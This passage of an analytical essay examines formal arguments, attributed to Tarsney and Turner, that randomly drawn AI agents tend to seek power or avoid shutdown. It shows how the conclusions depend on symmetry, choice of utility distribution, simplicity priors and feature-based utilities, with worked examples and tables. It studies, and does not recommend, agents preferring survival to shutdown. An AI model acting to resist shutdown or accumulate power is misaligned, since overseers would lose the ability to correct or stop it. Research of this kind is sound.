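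The reply also assumes that the agent's goals concern its inputs. An agent that wants paperclips to exist may care about paperclips it will never see, so a list of its inputs would leave out differences that matter to it. Its choices are better evidence of which differences matter. If it would never give up anything to shut down at noon instead of a minute later, we can treat the two as one outcome. But we can observe its choices only once it exists, and Gallow would warn against assuming such indifference in advance about an agent whose desires may be alien.

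### Swaps within groups

Partial exchangeability is a weaker condition than full symmetry. It requires a distribution to stay the same when we permute utilities within certain groups of outcomes, but not when we exchange them between groups. For example, we could group candy and chocolate as sweets and leave a hug on its own. The earlier belief that an agent probably likes either both sweets or neither can then satisfy this condition, even though it violates full symmetry.

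Partial exchangeability alone doesn't determine how the groups compare. If we put the 90 kinds of shutdown in one group and the nine other outcomes in another, the probability that some kind of shutdown is best could be anything from 0 to 1. To calculate it, we must also specify how similar the utilities within a group are and how the groups relate to each other. Suppose that all 99 utilities are normally distributed with the same mean and variance, that the utilities of any two shutdown outcomes have correlation ρ, that every other pair is independent, and that the agent can choose any outcome.

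| Correlation between kinds of shutdown | Probability that some kind of shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91% |
| 0.5 | About 60% |
| 0.9 | 27% |
| 0.99 | 14% |
| 1 | 10% |

A correlation of 0 gives the same answer as full symmetry over the 99 outcomes, and a correlation of 1 gives the same answer as treating shutdown as one outcome. In between, the more similar the versions of shutdown are, the less it matters how we divide it. But even with a correlation of 0.9, dividing shutdown into 90 outcomes almost triples the probability. This model lets us discuss how similar the agent finds the outcomes instead of arguing about whether they are the same, but we can't derive the correlation from ignorance.

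Some predictions require only that one particular exchange of outcomes leaves the distribution unchanged. The earlier argument for waiting, for example, uses only the exchange of candy and chocolate. If that exchange leaves the distribution unchanged, the agent waits with probability at least 1/2, whatever we believe about hugs. If every exchange leaves it unchanged, and we ignore ties, the probability is exactly 2/3.

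A defender of the claim about survival could argue in the same way. A surviving agent may have an option that closely resembles shutdown, such as staying switched on and doing nothing. If exchanging the utilities of these two outcomes leaves our distribution unchanged, survival is at least as likely as shutdown to lead to the agent's favourite outcome. The argument still works if we divide shutdown into 90 kinds, as long as we also divide idling into 90 matching kinds and can exchange each kind of shutdown with its match. But it shows only that the odds are at least even, and it fails if developers have trained the agent to prefer being off to sitting idle.

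## Which conclusions depend on the distribution

Even with a fixed list of outcomes and a symmetric distribution, some choices remain unpredictable. Suppose an agent will get candy, chocolate or a hug, and can choose one of two powers over the result. It can remove one outcome, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each, or raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. Tarsney uses this kind of choice to prove that no complete ranking of options by power predicts what random agents will do.

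### Removing one outcome or boosting one

We can rescale the agent's utilities so that its best outcome is worth 1, its middle one *m*, and its worst 0. If the agent removes an outcome, it removes the worst, and its expected utility is (1 + *m*)/2. If it boosts one, it boosts the best, and its expected utility is 3/5 + *m*/5. The first exceeds the second by (3*m* − 1)/10, so the agent prefers removing an outcome exactly when *m* is above 1/3.

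Exchanging utilities between outcomes may change which outcome is in the middle, but it doesn't change *m*. Removing an outcome is therefore better under all six members of the orbit of (1, 0.4, 0), and boosting one is better under all six members of the orbit of (1, 0.2, 0). The answer depends on how probability is distributed across orbits, which symmetry doesn't determine.

Tarsney describes two extreme kinds of agent. An easy-to-please agent finds most outcomes nearly as good as the best, so it mainly wants to avoid the few bad ones. With *m* at 1, its expected utility is 1 from removing the worst outcome and 0.8 from boosting. A hard-to-please agent finds most outcomes nearly as bad as the worst, so it wants to make its few favourites more likely. With *m* at 0, its expected utility is 0.6 from boosting and 0.5 from removing the worst outcome.

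Most distributions fall between these extremes:

| Distribution of utilities | Probability that removing is better |
|---|---|
| Two outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 100% |
| IID, negated exponential | 80% |
| IID, normal | 68% |
| IID, uniform | 67% |
| IID, exponential | 50% |
| One outcome worth 1, two worth 0 | 0% |

When three values are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the middle one is equally likely to fall anywhere between the lowest and highest, so *m* is above 1/3 with probability 2/3.

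The agent prefers to remove an outcome when the gap between the lowest and middle utilities is more than half the gap between the middle and highest utilities. With exponential utilities, these gaps are independent and exponential, and the lower one is half as large on average. Twice the lower gap then has the same distribution as the upper gap, so the agent prefers removal with probability 1/2. Negating the utilities swaps the two gaps. The lower gap now averages 1 and half the upper gap averages 1/4, so the agent prefers removal with probability 1/(1 + 1/4), or 4/5.

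How often the agent prefers to remove an outcome can still vary widely when the utilities are independent. If each utility is the hundredth power of a number picked uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest of the three is usually much larger than the other two, and the agent prefers to remove an outcome only about 2% of the time. If we subtract each of these utilities from 1, that rises to about 99%. In both cases the utilities are independent and identically distributed, and they meet all of Tarsney's conditions.

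### Why no complete ranking works

Tarsney's Proposition 5 follows from the two extreme kinds of agent, hard-to-please and easy-to-please. A complete ranking must put removing above boosting, put it below, or treat them as equal. If it puts removing above, a counterexample is a distribution that picks a hard-to-please agent with probability 99% and otherwise draws the three utilities independently and uniformly. This distribution is symmetric and regular, and it gives no probability to agents that are indifferent to everything, but a random agent boosts an outcome more than 99% of the time. If the ranking puts boosting above, a distribution that usually picks an easy-to-please agent is a counterexample in the same way. Either distribution also rules out treating the two as equal, which would require even odds.

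The proof works for three or more outcomes. With *n* outcomes, removing one gives each of the others a probability of 1/(*n* − 1), and boosting one gives it 3/(*n* + 2) and each of the others 1/(*n* + 2). With 100 outcomes, an easy-to-please agent that dislikes only one outcome has an expected utility of 1 if it removes that outcome and about 0.99 if it boosts another. A hard-to-please agent that likes only one outcome has an expected utility of about 0.029 if it boosts that outcome and 0.010 if it removes another.

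Tarsney considers one natural way to measure power with a single number, which is to take the highest probability that the agent can give to each set of outcomes and average these probabilities over all the sets. In the example with three outcomes, there are eight sets, including the empty one. An agent that can remove an outcome can give any single outcome a probability of 1/2 and any pair a probability of 1, for an average of 5.5/8, or about 0.69. An agent that can boost an outcome can give any single outcome 3/5 and any pair 4/5, for an average of 0.65. So this measure ranks removing higher and makes the wrong prediction about hard-to-please agents.

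None of Tarsney's four power relations ranks the two options, so none of them leads to this mistake. By mixing plans, an agent that can remove an outcome can get any lottery in which no outcome has a probability above 1/2, and an agent that can boost an outcome can get any lottery in which every outcome has a probability of at least 1/5. Neither set of lotteries contains the other, and permuting the outcomes changes neither set.

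Agents can also differ in ways that affect which power they want. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One power lets an agent choose any five and get one of them at random. Another lets it give one outcome a probability of 40% and rule out a second, with the other eight sharing the remaining 60% equally. An agent that values five outcomes at 1 and five at 0 has an expected utility of 1 with the first power and 0.7 with the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1, one at 0 and the other eight at 0.5 has an expected utility of 0.6 with the first and 0.7 with the second, so the two agents prefer different powers. Tarsney concludes that a notion of power that doesn't take into account the distribution agents' utilities are drawn from must either leave some options unranked or fail to predict choices.

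If we also assume that an agent is as likely to have any given utilities as their reflection, *m* has the same distribution as 1 − *m*. So *m* is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2, and in the original choice, removing an outcome is better at least half the time. But this assumption requires easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents to be equally common, which doesn't follow from ignorance about which outcome an agent prefers.

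### Almost complete control

Tarsney expects his results to be more useful for agents that can get nearly absolute power, and the three-outcome example largely supports this. Suppose a third option gives the agent an outcome of its choice with probability 95% and each of the other two with probability 2.5%. This option is worth 0.95 + 0.025*m*. Boosting is worth at most 0.8, so every agent that isn't indifferent among all three outcomes prefers the third option to boosting, whatever the distribution.

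The third option is better than removing an outcome only if *m* is below 18/19, or about 0.947. The probability of this is about 97% for IID exponential utilities, 95% for uniform ones and 90% for negated exponential ones. The likely choice is the same in all three cases, although the probability of preferring removal to boosting varied from 50% to 80%. But an easy-to-please agent with *m* at 1 can guarantee a good outcome by removing the bad one, while the third option leaves a 2.5% risk of the bad one. If nearly all agents are like this, the result reverses, and nearly all of them turn down the greater control of the third option.

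### Two IID distributions that disagree

Researchers often assume that utilities or rewards are IID to get numbers, but the numbers also depend on which distribution they choose. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example in which rewards are either 0 or 1 with equal probability, or uniform between 0 and 1. His figures fit the version of the candy example with a waiting state, where an agent can either go to candy and stay there forever, or pass through the waiting state and then stay forever with chocolate or a hug.

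At a discount rate of γ, going to candy is better if

R(candy) > (1 − γ)R(waiting) + γ × max(R(chocolate), R(hug)).

If the rewards are uniform, the probability that candy's reward exceeds the right-hand side is 1 minus the average of that side. The waiting state has an average reward of 1/2, and the larger of two uniform rewards has an average of 2/3. The agent therefore goes to candy with probability

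1 − (1 − γ)/2 − 2γ/3 = (3 − γ)/6.

If each reward is 0 or 1, there are 16 equally likely assignments. Candy is strictly best in five of them and ties for best in four others. If the agent picks at random among the best paths, it chooses candy in those four with probability 1/3, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3. Including the five strict wins, the total is 20/3 out of 16, so the overall probability of choosing candy is 10/24 for every discount rate between 0 and 1.

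| Discount rate | Candy, uniform rewards | Candy, rewards of 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.3% | 41.7% |
| 0.5 | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 0.9 | 35.0% | 41.7% |

The two distributions agree only when γ is 1/2. The result under the second distribution also depends on how the agent breaks ties. If it picks at random between the two directions instead of among the best paths, the probability of candy rises from 10/24 (about 41.7%) to 7/16 (about 43.8%). Tie-breaking doesn't matter under uniform rewards because ties have probability zero.

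Both distributions in this example make candy the less likely choice. In another example, Turner shows that the most likely action can differ between IID distributions. His figures fit a choice between candy forever and one step of chocolate followed by a hug forever. With uniform rewards, each option is equally likely to be better at every discount rate. For a distribution in which high rewards are common and low ones rare, Turner gives the probability of candy as (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20, which is about 54% at a discount rate of 0.5. This formula fits rewards distributed like the largest of three uniform draws, but the distribution Turner names is that of the larger of two, which gives about 53% at that discount rate.

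The second path averages two rewards, so one very low reward pulls the average down. When such rewards are rare but far below the rest, a single reward usually exceeds the average. It usually falls below the average if the rare rewards are high instead. With rewards distributed like the smallest of three uniform draws, the agent goes to candy only about 46% of the time.

### Distributions close to a symmetric one

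A prediction can still hold when the distribution is only approximately symmetric. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of utility functions. Turner proves that the probability that a given option is optimal differs between the two distributions by at most this distance. This follows directly because the utility functions that make the option optimal form one such set.

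In the original example, without a delay, an agent waits with probability 2/3 under a symmetric distribution without ties. If the actual distribution is within ten percentage points of a symmetric one, the agent waits with probability at least 56.7%. But the distribution that makes candy the favourite 90% of the time is 56.7 points from one that makes all six rankings equally likely, and the probability of waiting falls by the full 56.7 points, to 10%.

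Two agents can have almost identical utilities and still choose differently. Suppose one agent values candy at 0.001 and the other outcomes at 0, while another values chocolate at 0.001 and the others at 0. The first agent always takes candy, and the second always waits. Small differences matter because an agent's choices don't depend on the scale of its utilities.

The direction of a departure from symmetry matters as well as its size. Another of Turner's results implies that raising the utilities of an option's outcomes and lowering those of its rivals can never make the option less likely to be best. Suppose candy's utility is uniform between 0 and 1, and the utilities of chocolate and a hug are each uniform between 0 and 2. The agent then waits about 92% of the time, so the prediction that it will probably wait still holds. If candy's range is 0 to 2 and the other two range from 0 to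 1, the agent waits only a third of the time.

### Simplicity priors

A common alternative to symmetry is to assume that simple goals are more probable than complicated ones. A simplicity prior formalizes this assumption using a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another. It gives each program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), and gives each utility function a probability proportional to the total weight of the programs that compute it. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a function whose shortest program has 30 bits usually gets about a thousandth of the probability of one that needs 20.

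Simplicity priors are generally not symmetric, because they give more probability to utility functions with shorter programs. A utility function that follows an obvious pattern, such as "the sweeter the better", has a short program, while most of its permutations have no pattern and need longer ones. A simplicity prior would almost exclude the goals that lead agents to seek power if those goals were all complicated.

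Turner has proved a limit on this hope. Suppose one exchange of outcomes turns every utility function that favours candy into one that favours waiting. Take any program that computes a function of the first kind, and put an instruction in front of it to exchange candy and chocolate. The longer program computes a function of the second kind. If the instruction takes *c* bits, the new program has 2^(−*c*) times the weight of the old one, and different programs remain different after the addition. Adding up the weights gives

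P(waiting is better) ≥ 2^(−*c*) × P(candy is better).

The same argument applies whenever a single exchange turns every goal that favours one option into a goal that favours another option with more possibilities. The goals that favour the larger option then have at least a fixed fraction of the probability of the goals that favour the smaller one. This fraction depends on the environment and the programming language.

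This fraction can be tiny, such as 1/1,024 for a ten-bit instruction. Since chocolate and a hug can each take candy's place, the argument then guarantees only that the agent waits with a probability of at least about 0.2%, ignoring ties. An equally valid argument runs in reverse. Exchanging candy with chocolate or a hug also turns goals that favour waiting into goals that favour candy, so the agent takes candy with a probability of at least about 0.1%. The probability of waiting could therefore be anywhere from about 0.2% to about 99.9%.

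Under a simplicity prior, the guarantee also doesn't improve much as the larger option grows. Under a symmetric distribution, an option that contains *n* copies of a smaller one is at least as good as the smaller one with probability at least *n*/(*n* + 1), which approaches 1 as *n* grows. Under a simplicity prior, the program must also specify which copy to use. With 128 copies, this takes about seven bits, which divides the weight of each new program by 128. Summing over all 128 copies only makes up for that loss. Shorter names for the copies don't avoid the problem, because the weights of the names can't add up to more than 1 in a language of this kind.

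Turner at first claimed that the fraction was the same for every environment. He later withdrew the claim because his proof finds the right exchange by searching through a description of the environment, and the length of that description counts toward the length of the program. The proof may therefore guarantee almost nothing for a complicated environment.

Turner still considers the bound very loose, since it counts only the goals that programs produce by rearranging other goals. Many goals that favour power may have short programs of their own. But the choice of language can favour either side. A language with a one-word command for "candy is best" gives that goal a high probability. Turner gives this as one reason he can't prove that power-seeking goals get at least half the probability.

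Giving simpler utility functions more weight also does not necessarily restore the tendency to survive when utilities depend on whole histories. In the earlier game with buttons A and B, pressing A first turned off the light for good. A utility function that gives one point for every press of A has a very short program, and an agent with that function turns the light off at once. A function that gives one point for every green light is about as simple and has the opposite effect. To predict the agent's choice, we would have to compare the total weights of all such functions, and the proof does not include that comparison.

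### Smooth utilities

A commenter on Turner's work objected that the sets of utility functions people use are not closed under permutation. People tend to specify functions that vary smoothly or depend on a few quantities, and permuting such a function often produces one that nobody would write down. The commenter expected the basic argument to hold for most natural sets, but didn't know how far it would extend.

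Suppose the outcomes are five drinks that differ only in sweetness, and every agent likes a drink less the further it is from the agent's ideal sweetness. There are 120 ways to assign five different utilities to the drinks. Only 16 of these have a single peak as sweetness increases, so an orbit count gives most of its weight to functions that don't fit the pattern.

Suppose an agent can take one of the drinks now, or wait and choose from the other four. Under a symmetric distribution without ties, it waits with probability 80%, whichever drink is available now. If the 16 assignments with a single peak are equally likely, the middle drink is the favourite in six of them and the least sweet in one, so the agent waits with probability 62.5% when the middle drink is available now and 93.75% when the least sweet one is. If every agent instead thinks that sweeter is always better or always worse,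 the middle drink is never the favourite, so an agent offered it always waits. Smoothness can therefore make waiting more or less likely than it is under a symmetric distribution.

A smooth distribution may still have some symmetry. For example, reversing the order of the drinks might leave the distribution unchanged, because a preference for sweeter drinks is as likely as a preference for less sweet ones. If an agent must either take the least sweet drink now or wait and choose between the two sweetest, reversal turns every utility function that favours taking the drink now into one that favours waiting. The agent is therefore at least as likely to wait as to take the least sweet drink now.

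But reversal doesn't help if waiting leads to a choice between the second and third drinks. Agents that love both extremes and dislike the middle would all take the least sweet drink immediately, and reversal can leave a distribution of only such agents unchanged. We could rule this out by requiring the distribution to stay the same when the first and second drinks are exchanged, but a smooth distribution generally doesn't meet that requirement.

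### Utilities that depend on a few features

When goals depend on only a few features of an outcome, Turner writes the utility function as a weighted sum:

u(o) = α₁f₁(o) + α₂f₂(o) + … + αₖfₖ(o),

where the f's describe the outcome and the α's are the weights. An exchange of features swaps their weights.

Suppose the features are sweetness, with weight *s*, and company, with weight *w*. Candy has only sweetness, a hug has only company, and chocolate shared with a friend has both, so their utilities are *s*, *w* and *s* + *w*. With weights of 0.3 and 0.5, these are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Swapping the utilities of candy and shared chocolate would make candy worth 0.8, a hug 0.5 and shared chocolate 0.3. No weights produce these utilities, because shared chocolate must be worth the sum of the other two.

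Turner proves that the copying argument still works if an exchange of outcomes corresponds to an exchange of features. For example, an agent can take candy now, which has only sweetness, or wait and choose between a hug, which has only company, and shared chocolate, which has both. Exchanging sweetness with company turns candy into a hug and leaves shared chocolate unchanged, so every pair of weights that favours candy becomes one that favours waiting. At least half of every orbit of weights therefore makes waiting at least as good as taking the candy. But the bound of 2/3 for two copies no longer applies, because no exchange of features turns candy into shared chocolate.

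The probability can fall below 2/3. Suppose the two weights are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and each is as likely to be positive as negative.

| Weight of sweetness | Weight of company | Probability of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 100% |
| Positive | Negative | 0% |
| Negative | Positive | 100% |
| Negative | Negative | 50% |

The four cases are equally likely, so the agent waits with probability 5/8. If both weights are always positive, it always waits, because shared chocolate is better than candy. Swapping the features leaves both distributions unchanged, so the difference comes from whether agents can dislike a feature.

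The guarantee also requires that our beliefs about the weights stay the same if we swap sweetness and company. If developers reward sweetness and ignore company, the agent may well have a high weight for sweetness and none for company. The agent then values candy and shared chocolate equally and has no reason to prefer waiting. Even a small dislike of company would make it take the candy.

### What each conclusion requires

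The table lists conclusions about random agents and the assumptions behind them. The last column describes what can happen when an assumption fails or the distribution differs from the one assumed.

| Conclusion | Main assumption | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| An agent takes an option if every lottery that its rival offers is in the interior of the set it offers | Non-uniformity only | An agent indifferent to all outcomes picks at random |
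| An agent is more likely to take an option that offers everything its rival does and more | Regularity | The odds are even if no agent wants the additional lotteries |
| An option with *n* copies of its rival is at least as good with probability *n*/(*n* + 1) or more | Symmetry | An agent trained to like candy waits only 10% of the time |
| Either of two acts is equally likely to be better | Reflection symmetry of all the utilities together | Certain candy beats an even lottery with probability 4/9 for exponential utilities |
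| In a grand-world decision, each of *n* acts is best with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ | Independence, with reflection symmetry | An outcome whose utility is always halfway between two others is never the unique best |
| Removing one of three outcomes is better than boosting one with probability 2/3 | An exact distribution, such as IID uniform | The probability can be anything from 0 to 1 |
| With a waiting state and a discount rate of 0.9, an agent goes to candy with probability 35% | An exact distribution, such as IID uniform | The probability is 41.7% if rewards are 0 or 1 |
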